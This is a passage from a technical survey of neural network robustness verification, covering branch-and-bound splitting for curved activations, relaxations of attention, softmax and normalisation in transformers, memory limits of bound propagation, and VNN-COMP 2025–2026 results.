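A ReLU network with N neurons therefore needs at most 2^N subproblems, but no such limit exists for tanh or GELU. But a certificate only needs a positive bound, so finitely many splits are enough in principle if the true margin is above zero.

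The running example, tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x) for x between −1 and 1, shows the effect of a single split at x = 0. On the right half, the first neuron's interval shrinks from [−0.5, 1.5] to [0.5, 1.5], and its lower line becomes the chord, 0.443x + 0.462. The second neuron's tangent with the same slope is 0.443x + 0.319. The x terms cancel, leaving a bound of 0.143.

| Lines | No split | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
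|---|---|---|---|
| Least-area | 0.034 | 0.281 | 0.050 |
| Tuned | 0.094 | 0.299 | 0.143 |
| True minimum | 0.144 | 0.299 | 0.144 |

The bound for the whole region is the lower of the two halves' bounds. With tuned lines, one split closes almost all of the gap that separate relaxations left. With least-area lines, one split raises the bound only from 0.034 to 0.050, so splitting works best with tuning.

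### Carrying the split through the network

Splitting a neuron shortens its interval and also excludes some inputs, but ordinary linear bound propagation ignores the exclusion. A linear program can include it as a constraint, but solving one for each subproblem is slow. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a way to include the constraint in the backward pass.

Suppose a branch requires y ≥ p for some neuron. Then β(y − p) is at least 0 in that branch for any β ≥ 0, so subtracting it from a lower bound on the margin leaves a valid lower bound. The subtraction also changes the coefficient of y, which can raise the bound's minimum over the region.

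In the example, splitting the first neuron at 0.5 gives a branch in which x ≥ 0. With the tangent at 1 as the second neuron's upper line, the margin in this branch is at least 0.023x + 0.120. A backward pass that ignores the split minimizes this bound at x = −1 and gets 0.097. Subtracting βx with β = 0.023 removes the x term and raises the bound to 0.120.

Each β is a Lagrange multiplier that a gradient search can tune together with the slopes of the lines. Wang and colleagues developed this method, β-CROWN, for ReLU networks and report that it was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

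### Early splitting for sigmoid and tanh

VeriNet was an early verifier that split curved activations. It splits the neuron whose relaxation error contributes most to the output bounds, at the point where the activation is halfway between its two end values, and passes the resulting constraints to a linear programming solver. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested it on sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020). They proved the method complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid and tanh networks.

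GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends splitting to any nonlinear function that linear bound propagation can handle, including products of two variables. It bounds each subproblem with optimized linear relaxations and enforces the split constraints with Lagrange multipliers, as β-CROWN does. The new parts are the rules for choosing which neuron to split and where to split its interval.

### Where to split

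A ReLU has only one useful split point, but a curved function can be split anywhere in its interval. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises the total area between the lower and upper lines on the two pieces.

For tanh on [−0.5, 1.5] with least-area lines, splitting at the midpoint, 0.5, leaves an area of 0.096. Splitting at the best point, about 0.67, leaves 0.080. VeriNet's rule would split at 0.225 and leave 0.18, because most of the curved part stays in one piece.

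Finding the best point to split for every neuron during verification would take too long, so GenBaB computes a table beforehand. The table covers intervals between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01 for functions of one variable and 0.1 for functions of two. During verification, GenBaB looks up the closest interval and splits at the midpoint if the table has no valid point. Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid, 82 seconds for GELU and about 12 minutes for an LSTM or a vision transformer. GenBaB reuses the same table for all images on a given network.

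If an intermediate value feeds several nonlinear functions, as in an LSTM, one split affects them all, so GenBaB minimises the total area of their relaxations.

### Which neuron to split

Whether a split helps can depend on which neuron the verifier splits. In the example, with tuned lines throughout, splitting the first neuron at 0.5 and leaving the second's interval unchanged raises the bound from 0.094 to 0.143. Splitting only the second neuron, at 0, leaves the bound at 0.094, because the loose part of the relaxation is the first neuron's chord.

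Computing the true improvement for every candidate would require a full bound computation for each one. GenBaB estimates it instead:

1. For each candidate neuron, draw new lines for the two pieces of its interval.
2. Use them to write the margin's lower bound as a linear function of the neuron's input.
3. Replace that input with its own linear bound in terms of the image, which the verifier saved during the first bound computation.
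4. Take the minimum over the input region as the estimated bound for each piece.

Step 3 is a shortcut past all the earlier layers. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops before this step and drops the remaining linear terms, which makes its estimates less accurate.

### Results on CIFAR-10

As in the earlier test of tuned lines, Shi and colleagues used networks trained to resist attacks, with 100 hard images per network and a radius of 1/255. They allowed 300 seconds per image. "Basic splitting" in the table uses a generalised BaBSR rule and always splits at the midpoint.

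| Network (layers × neurons) | Tuned lines, no splitting | Basic splitting | With shortcut rule | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
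| Sine, 4 × 200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Across all 12 networks, the number of certified images rose from 271 to 558. Basic splitting added 90, the shortcut rule 170 and the precomputed split points 27. The shortcut rule accounted for most of the overall gain, but basic splitting contributed more on GELU networks. On the widest GELU network, the shortcut rule and precomputed split points certified no more images than basic splitting alone.

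Splitting helps less as networks get wider. For GELU, the gain was 38 images with 100 neurons per layer, 32 with 200 and 12 with 500. A wider network has more neurons to split, and each split addresses a smaller part of the total error. Splitting just 20 neurons once each gives about a million subproblems.

Splitting gave mixed results at larger radii. On four-layer networks with 100 neurons per layer and a radius of 2/255, it raised the number of certified images from 39 to 65 with GELU and from 33 to 56 with sigmoid. At 8/255, it raised the number from 16 to 37 with sigmoid but only from 34 to 35 with GELU. On a small GELU ResNet with two residual blocks, trained at 2/255, the number rose from 24 to 74.

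### When splitting adds nothing

On the eight normally trained MNIST networks from the earlier comparisons, splitting added only 32 images to the 553 that tuned lines had certified. The number of certified images rose from 84 to 92 on the convolutional sigmoid network, but stayed at 62 on the sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons and at 65 on the tanh network with six layers of 100.

An attack found no counterexample for 92 images on that sigmoid network, so 30 remain undecided. Shi and colleagues say the initial bounds on such images are typically too loose for splitting to fix, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness. Still, GenBaB certified at least as many images as VeriNet on all six fully connected networks. On the tanh networks, it certified 202 images in total, compared with VeriNet's 77.

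### How to catch an unsound verifier

Another verifier, Marabou, produced an error on the same sigmoid network. Marabou's published result was 96 certified images out of 100, but the attack had found counterexamples for eight, so at least four of the certificates must be false. The upper bound from an attack can therefore also be used to check a verifier's soundness.

This check fails if the attack misses the counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported certifying every case in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other verifier found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

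One collection of 26 networks has 206 known counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. The networks use ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, and some are vision transformers. Each was trained to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else, and any counterexample that a stronger attack then found was discarded. Testing verifiers on the collection revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

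The version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses only ReLU networks, so it doesn't test the relaxations of curved functions.

### LSTMs and vision transformers

GenBaB can also split the inputs to products and divisions, which LSTMs and transformers contain. The next table gives its results on these types of networks. The radius is 0.01 for the MNIST network and 1/255 for the others.

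| Network | Attack upper bound | No splitting | ReLUs split only | All functions split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MNIST | 98 | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 neurons | 100 | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 neurons | 100 | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
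| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

The improvement on vision transformers is the largest in the paper, but almost all of it comes from splitting ReLUs, which these small models use where standard vision transformers use GELU. Splitting the other functions certified only one or two more images per network, so the results are weak evidence about transformers with GELU. On the LSTMs, which contain no ReLUs, the gain was at most five images.

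GenBaB also increased the number of images verified on three small self-attention networks for MNIST. Out of 500 images per network, the number rose from 444 to 450, from 388 to 455 and from 176 to 232. On a power grid control benchmark that combines ReLU, sigmoid, sine and products, GenBaB proved all 22 properties for which an attack found no counterexample. The verifier proved 16 without splitting, and 21 when it split only the ReLUs using the same rule.

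### Using a split to tighten other neurons

GenBaB does not recompute the intervals of the other neurons after a split because that would take too long. This is why splitting the second neuron in the example had no effect. The split requires x ≥ 0 in one branch. If the verifier used this constraint, the first neuron's interval would shrink to [0.5, 1.5] and that branch's bound would rise to 0.143.

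Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, recover this information at low cost. If a branch requires y ≥ p, then y's linear upper bound must also be at least p. This gives a linear constraint on the input, which can be written as

a·x + c ≤ 0.

The faster variant shrinks the input box to fit the constraint. For an input xᵢ with aᵢ > 0, it sets the other inputs to the values that minimize their terms and solves for xᵢ, which gives a new upper limit on xᵢ. A negative aᵢ gives a lower limit in the same way. The verifier then re-evaluates each neuron's stored linear bounds over the smaller box. In one example with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating the bounds again.

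The slower variant skips the box and minimises a neuron's linear bound directly under the constraint. With one constraint, the problem has a single multiplier, and the method finds the exact answer by sorting the points where the objective changes slope. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this was about 880 times faster than a standard linear programming solver limited to 10 iterations.

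Both variants work with any activation function, because they need only linear constraints. In the one robustness test beyond pure ReLU networks, on a vision transformer benchmark, certified accuracy rose from 59% to 61% and the average time per certified image fell from 22 to 11 seconds. On a controller benchmark, where the verifier splits the input box, the slower variant reduced the number of subproblems by 96% and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds.

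### Cutting planes and newer branching rules

A cutting plane is a linear constraint that removes points the network cannot produce from a relaxation, without removing any it can. GCP-CROWN, from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), adds such constraints to the backward pass using additional multipliers, much as β-CROWN does for splits. The constraints can link several neurons, so the verifier gets some of the benefit of a multi-neuron relaxation without using a linear programming solver to compute the bounds.

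GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives them from the branch-and-bound search. If the verifier has already proved the property for one combination of active and inactive ReLUs, a cut can exclude that combination from other subproblems. This made cuts usable on networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

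These cuts rely on each ReLU having two states, which tanh and GELU lack. The GCP-CROWN paper says extending its method beyond piecewise linear functions can be non-trivial. A version for curved functions would need to describe which part of its interval each neuron is in, and those parts would depend on the split point.

Most recent branching rules are also restricted to splitting on ReLUs. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try out two levels of ReLU splits before committing to one. In Marabou, this raised the number of solved cases on one benchmark from 30 to 47. In α,β-CROWN, which already looks one level ahead, it solved only two more cases across six networks but reduced the average time.

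*Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the branching rule. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of ReLU states that were found to be impossible in earlier queries. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also defines its rule for ReLUs that can switch state.

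CLIPPER, from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), is an exception. It is designed for neural controllers with any activation function that bound propagation supports. It splits either a neuron's interval or the range of a physical variable such as position or speed, and uses the gradient of the bound to choose between them. On a suite of 12 problems, it proved six of the eight specifications that hold. The systems have at most 12 state variables. CLIPPER splits intervals at the midpoint, so it doesn't improve on GenBaB's choice of split points.

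GenBaB remains the main method for image classifiers with curved activations. Ladner and colleagues list it as the part of α,β-CROWN that handled splitting for general nonlinear functions in the 2026 competition.

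## What else has to be relaxed in a transformer?

In a transformer, a verifier also has to relax multiplication, softmax and division. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Each block first mixes information between tokens, a step called attention, and then passes every token through a small feed-forward network. GELU appears only in the feed-forward part.

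For attention, the block computes three vectors from each token with linear maps: a query q, a key k and a value v. If the queries and keys have d entries, token i's score for token j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d.

Softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. Queries, keys, weights and values all change with the image, so computing the scores from queries and keys and averaging the values both multiply one uncertain quantity by another. Around these steps, layer normalisation divides each token by a quantity that also depends on the image.

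The base-size Vision Transformer for ImageNet has 197 tokens of width 768. In each block, computing the attention scores takes about 30 million multiplications of two uncertain numbers, and computing the weighted averages takes another 30 million. The block applies GELU only about 600,000 times.

### Four planes around a product

Suppose x lies between l₁ and u₁, and y between l₂ and u₂. Then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound on xy. The other three corners of the box give similar bounds, known as the McCormick inequalities:

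- xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂
- xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂
- xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂
- xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂.

Together, the two lower and two upper planes describe the convex hull of the product's graph over the box. For x in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4], the lower planes are 2x + y − 2 and 4x + 3y − 12. At the centre, (2, 3), the product is 6, both lower planes give 5, and both upper planes give 7. The error at the centre is always the product of the two half-widths, so halving both intervals divides it by four.

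Linear bound propagation needs one lower and one upper plane. The first lower plane is exact at (1, 2) but 4 too low at (3, 4), while the second is exact at (3, 4) but 4 too low at (1, 2). Both have the same average error over the box, so they tie under the least-area rule. CrownBaF, a transformer verifier from 2020, always uses the first.

The hull also treats x and y as independent. If x and y are the same number between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but the planes allow a product of −1 at x = y = 0. Queries and keys come from the same tokens, so the relaxation of attention loses some tightness this way.

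### Refining the planes with ReLU

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both lower planes, L₁ and L₂. The larger of the two is a tighter bound than either, and a ReLU can express it:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

This expression is not linear, but verifiers already know how to bound a ReLU from below by a line αt, with α between 0 and 1. Substituting that line gives

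xy ≥ (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂.

Every α gives a sound plane, and the upper planes work the same way. CrownBaF's choice corresponds to α = 0.

The method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The faster one sets α to 0 or 1 using the area rule for ReLU, which compares how far L₂ − L₁ can rise above 0 with how far it can fall below. In the example, L₂ − L₁ is 2x + 2y − 10, which ranges from −4 to 4. The range is symmetric about 0 for every box, so the rule always produces a tie if the verifier computes the range from the box alone. Any gain from this version must come from a tighter range or from how the software breaks ties.

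The slower version tunes every α by gradient search, as α-CROWN does for activations, and stops once the bound on the margin is positive. Shi and colleagues had already added the same tunable mixture of planes to α,β-CROWN for GenBaB. BuFFeT's published comparisons use CrownBaF as the baseline, so they do not show an advantage over α,β-CROWN.

The tests covered ten text classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. Eight were standard transformers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers and a width of 512, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. All ten used ReLU, and the eight standard transformers used a layer normalisation without the division, which removes one difficulty. For each of 140 tasks per model, the verifier searched for the largest radius at which it could certify the label when one word's vector changes. The radius limits the sum of the absolute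 changes to the vector's entries.

With one layer, the certified radii were about the same as CrownBaF's. With six layers, the rule's radii were up to 1.8 times as large as CrownBaF's, and the gradient search's were up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT the largest ratio was about 2.7. These ratios are from the best individual tasks, and Liu and colleagues show the radii themselves only in plots. The rule did worse than CrownBaF on a few tasks, and the gradient search did worse than CrownBaF on one.

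The average times per task on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, were:

| Model | CrownBaF | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Across both datasets, gradient search took 34 to 97 times as long as CrownBaF.

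### Softmax: bounding the steps separately

The softmax weight of token 1 is

p₁ = 1/(1 + the sum over the other tokens j of e^(sⱼ − s₁)).

In softmax, every attention score affects every weight, so a verifier cannot relax the weights one input at a time. Earlier transformer verifiers put linear bounds on the exponentials, the sum and the reciprocal in turn. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived tighter bounds by keeping some of the steps nonlinear.

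Two tokens are enough to see the difference. If t is the second score minus the first, then p₁ = 1/(1 + e^t). Let t run from −2 to 2, so that p₁ runs from 0.881 down to 0.119. At t = 0 the true weight is 0.5, and the methods give these bounds:

| Method | Lower bound at t = 0 | Upper bound at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear bounds at each step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved exponential, then reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
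| Curved bounds through the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |
| Convex hull | 0.473 | 0.527 |

The step-by-step upper bound is looser than the constant one. The method first bounds e^t from below by its tangent at −1, which is 0 at t = −2, where e^t is 0.135. The computed range of 1 + e^t therefore starts at 1 instead of 1.135. The line above the reciprocal has to be valid over this wider range, so the second step adds its own error to the error from the first.

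Keeping e^t as a curve avoids the first error. The logarithmic version is better still because log p₁ = −log(1 + e^t) is concave and so serves as its own upper bound, and only the final exponential needs a chord. Wei and colleagues prove that this upper bound is at least as tight as the one through the reciprocal for any number of tokens. They prove the corresponding result for the lower bounds only for two tokens.

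To use a curved bound in linear bound propagation, the verifier takes a tangent plane to the finished bound, so it linearises once instead of at every step. On an MNIST network with self-attention and 98.2% accuracy, this raised the share of certified images from 30.0% to 71.6% at a radius of 5/256. On a transformer for film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also tried the logarithmic bound on their three-layer film-review model at a fixed radius. The logarithmic bound improved the bound on the margin by an average of 1.2%, tuning the product planes by 0.5%, and both together by 1.6%.

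### The exact minimum over the scores

These bounds ignore how the rest of the network uses the weights. When a backward pass reaches softmax, it has a coefficient cⱼ for each weight pⱼ and only needs the minimum of the sum of cⱼpⱼ. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) showed how to compute this minimum exactly when each score has its own interval.

The sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising one score moves the average towards that token's coefficient, so with the other scores fixed, its best value is at one end of its interval. At the minimum, the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and all others have their lowest. After sorting the coefficients of K tokens, the verifier has to check only K + 1 combinations instead of 2^K.

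For coefficients 0, 1 and 3 and scores between −1 and 1, the four candidates are 1.33, 0.43, 0.66 and 1.33, so the minimum is 0.43. No method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can prove a higher bound.

On a small attention model that separates the digits 0 and 1, the share of correctly classified images certified at a radius of 0.03 rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.02, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. For a full block with a feed-forward part, trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, certified accuracy at 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 70.8%. All these models have a single block. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the remaining looseness partly to treating the scores as independent of one another and of the values.

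### Normalisation and gated units

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If an entry minus the mean lies between −1 and 1 and the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the quotient a range of −10 to 10. The true range can be much smaller, because the entries also determine the standard deviation. With d entries, the quotient cannot exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, which is 1.7 for four entries and 27.7 for 768.

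Many language models instead use root-mean-square normalisation, which doesn't subtract the mean (*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, 2025). Its output is also bounded for every input, with a Euclidean length of at most √d times the largest scaling weight (*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, 2025). These limits keep the verifier's bounds from growing indefinitely, but they don't shrink with the perturbation radius, so the verifier still needs a local relaxation of the division. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) propagates worst-case error bounds through this normalisation and through attention in large language models, but those bounds cover rounding errors, which are much smaller than adversarial perturbations.

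Gated units add more products. SwiGLU, which *Chronicals* (2026) lists in the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models, computes

SiLU(W₁x) × (W₂x), entry by entry.

A verifier could bound SiLU with the lines described earlier and the product with McCormick planes, but this would again ignore that both factors depend on the same x. *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes that the slope of SwiGLU is unbounded over all inputs but bounded on any bounded region. The transformer verifiers in this section have no published results on SwiGLU.

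Some researchers remove the difficult operations instead of relaxing them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* replaced all 25 normalisations in a GPT-2-sized model with fixed linear maps. After further training, the model's loss was only 0.0087 higher, at 3.2056. *LipShiFT* (2025) certifies a vision transformer that uses a simple shift operation in place of attention.

### Zonotopes, from DeepT to GPT-2

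DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, represents the network's values with a zonotope. Each value is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables between −1 and 1. Different values share these variables, so the verifier can track how they vary together. Multiplying two values creates products of noise variables, which a zonotope cannot represent, so DeepT encloses them using new, independent noise variables. DeepT also uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1, which CrownBaF does not.

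Shi and colleagues later ran DeepT on their four small vision transformers, using only images that plain CROWN could not certify. DeepT certified at most one image per network. Tuned linear bounds certified more on every network, even without splitting.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial zonotopes, which keep products of noise variables. If x and y both equal the noise variable a, their product is stored as a², which the verifier can bound between 0 and 1. The product of queries and keys then needs no relaxation unless normalisation comes first, but multiplying two polynomials multiplies their numbers of terms.

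They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, by checking whether each token keeps its highest attention weight on the same token. In the first layer, at a perturbation radius of 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases and CROWN certified 43.5%, compared with an upper bound of 72.7% from attacks. In the second layer, the method certified 47.9% and CROWN 0.2%, compared with an upper bound of 78.1%.

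### The largest certified transformers

The same paper reports that, at a radius of 0.002, GPT-2's most likely next word stayed ahead of the next 19 candidates in 45 of 50 cases, and ahead of the rest of the vocabulary in 20. These results are not proofs in the sense used here, because beyond the first layer the method replaces the network with a linear approximation, estimates the error from samples, and then multiplies that estimate by a safety factor of 2. An attack found no counterexample, but sampling can miss the largest error. A proved bound on the error exists, but it is much looser, and the reported output results do not use it.

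The first-layer attention results for GPT-2 are deterministic and do not depend on sampling, but they concern one layer's attention weights, not the model's answer.

| Model | Blocks | Input region | Deterministic output certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer on CIFAR-10 (Shi and colleagues) | 2 | All 3,072 pixel values, 1/255 each | Yes |
| TinyBERT (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | One word's vector, 312 values | Yes |
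| Text transformer (Liu and colleagues) | 6 | One word's vector, 512 values | Yes |
| GPT-2 small (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) | 12 | All word vectors, 0.002 per entry | No, uses a sampled error estimate |

The six-layer text transformer is therefore the largest of these networks with a deterministic certificate for its output. Its blocks contain roughly 9 million weights. The certified radius varies from sentence to sentence.

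Certificates for text may also cover few or no word changes, because the regions are sets of vectors and few or none of the vectors near a word may belong to another word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest word swap, so certificates at those radii do not cover replacing even one word. For images, every point in the region is a possible input, but the vision transformer in the table has only two blocks, compared with twelve in the base-size ImageNet model.

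## How large a network can be certified today?

The largest image classifier in the verification competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. In 2025 the leading verifier proved 17 of its 18 properties. But VGG-16 uses ReLU, and some of the properties allow only one pixel to change. For classifiers whose hidden neurons all have curved activations, the published tests described in earlier sections go no further than CIFAR-10, whose images have 1/49 as many input values as ImageNet's.

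### The memory for one layer

Suppose a verifier bounds a layer of 50,176 neurons, arranged as 256 channels of 14 by 14. ResNet-18 has layers of this size. If each neuron's bound has one coefficient for each of the 150,528 input values, the matrix has

150,528 × 50,176 ≈ 7.6 billion entries.

At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes about 30 gigabytes. The verifier needs two such matrices, one for the lower bound and one for the upper bound. The largest graphics processor (GPU) available in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory.

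Most of the entries are zero in the early layers, because a convolutional neuron sees only a small window of the image. A neuron in VGG-16's first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which is 27 values. The windows grow with depth:

| Convolutional layer of VGG-16 | Neurons | Window (pixels) | Full matrix | Window entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,211,264 | 3 × 3 | 1,934 GB | 0.35 GB |
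| 7 | 802,816 | 40 × 40 | 483 GB | 15 GB |
| 10 | 401,408 | 92 × 92 | 242 GB | 41 GB |
| 13 | 100,352 | 196 × 196 | 60 GB | 46 GB |

Storing only the windows cuts memory by a factor of more than 5,000 in the first layer but by only about a quarter in the last convolutional layer. The fully connected layers after it depend on the whole image.

GPUPoly, a 2021 verifier, uses these windows to run DeepPoly's backward pass on a GPU. It handled a ReLU residual network with about a million neurons. The auto_LiRPA library has a similar mode that stores convolutional coefficients as small patches.

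Batching reduces memory further. Each neuron's bound is a separate row of the matrix, so the verifier can compute 1,000 rows at a time, keep only the resulting intervals and reuse the memory. The layer of 50,176 neurons takes 51 batches, each of which needs 0.6 gigabytes at the input. The rows are longer partway through the backward pass. VGG-16's first layers have 3.2 million neurons each, so 1,000 full rows there take 12.8 gigabytes.

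### The work that remains

Batching doesn't reduce the number of operations. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs. Its last convolutional layer alone has 100,352 neurons, so bounding each from below and above takes about 200,000 backward passes, compared with 999 for bounding the margins against the 999 rival classes.

This is why, as Zhou and colleagues note, verifiers often run the full propagation through a large network only once, before splitting begins. Their earlier example took 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with 6,244 hidden neurons, and VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many.

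When the verifier tunes its lines, the 999 rival classes require a lot of memory because the best slopes differ from one margin to another. Storing a separate slope for each of 13.6 million neurons and each of 999 margins would take 54 gigabytes, plus the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. Sharing slopes between classes saves memory but loosens some of the bounds. A verifier can also drop a class as soon as it proves that the class's margin is positive, and tune only for the rest.

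With 20 tuning steps, the whole calculation takes at least 20 times as long, and longer if the verifier also tunes the bounds on hidden neurons.

If VGG-16 used GELU, the verifier could skip far fewer neurons, because almost every neuron that the perturbation reaches would need its own slopes.

### Why depth also loosens the bounds

The second problem with depth is that a loose bound in one layer widens the intervals in the next, and more memory and faster processors would not solve this.

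Curved activations are especially sensitive to this. On an interval from −r to r, the chord lies above GELU and the parallel line y/2 lies below it, with a vertical gap of r(Φ(r) − ½) between them. The corresponding gap for ReLU is r/2.

| r | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for GELU | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1.60 |
| Gap for ReLU | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

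GELU's relaxation is much tighter than ReLU's when the interval is narrow. But doubling the interval's width quadruples GELU's gap and only doubles ReLU's, so GELU loses its advantage as the intervals widen.

A simplified model shows what this does over many layers. Suppose every neuron's true input range is −r₀ to r₀, and the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 10. Count only the relaxation error from the layer immediately before. The errors then widen the computed range by 10 times the gap, or 5 times the gap on each side:

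next r = r₀ + 5r(Φ(r) − ½).

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed r when r₀ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Computed r when r₀ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 3.30 |

With r₀ = 0.1, the computed range settles at less than 1.4 times the true one. With r₀ = 0.2, it is more than 16 times too wide by the eighth layer and keeps growing. The threshold between these two behaviors is about r₀ = 0.125. In a real network the weights vary and errors from all earlier layers add up, so the numbers would differ. But the model suggests why a deep network can be certifiable at one radius and far from certifiable at twice that radius.

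With ReLU, the same calculation multiplies the range by about 2.5 per layer at any radius. This overstates the growth in real ReLU networks, because the calculation assumes that every neuron's interval is centred on 0, whereas neurons whose inputs cannot change sign add no error.

### The competition's rules and ranking

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, is the most useful record of performance at scale because the organisers run all the tools themselves, on cloud machines of equal cost. Teams choose one of three machines, of which one has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a GPU. The time limit for all the cases in a benchmark combined is normally six hours.

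*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The organisers concluded that the best tools were converging on the same design, which combines linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

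The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 cases in 30 benchmarks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was a new tool, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope tuning, but its description mentions this tuning only for ReLU.

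SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, came ninth. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It still finished ahead of four other tools, though one, Agate, lost points because of a late bug in its counterexample output.

### Results on the largest image benchmarks

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2025 on VGG-16 and three other image benchmarks. All four returned in 2026.

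| Benchmark | Nonlinear functions | Perturbation | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | ReLU, max pooling | From one pixel to all 150,528 values; radius not stated | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | ReLU | 9,408 values; radius not stated | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Two ResNets on CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 3,072 values; radius not stated | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
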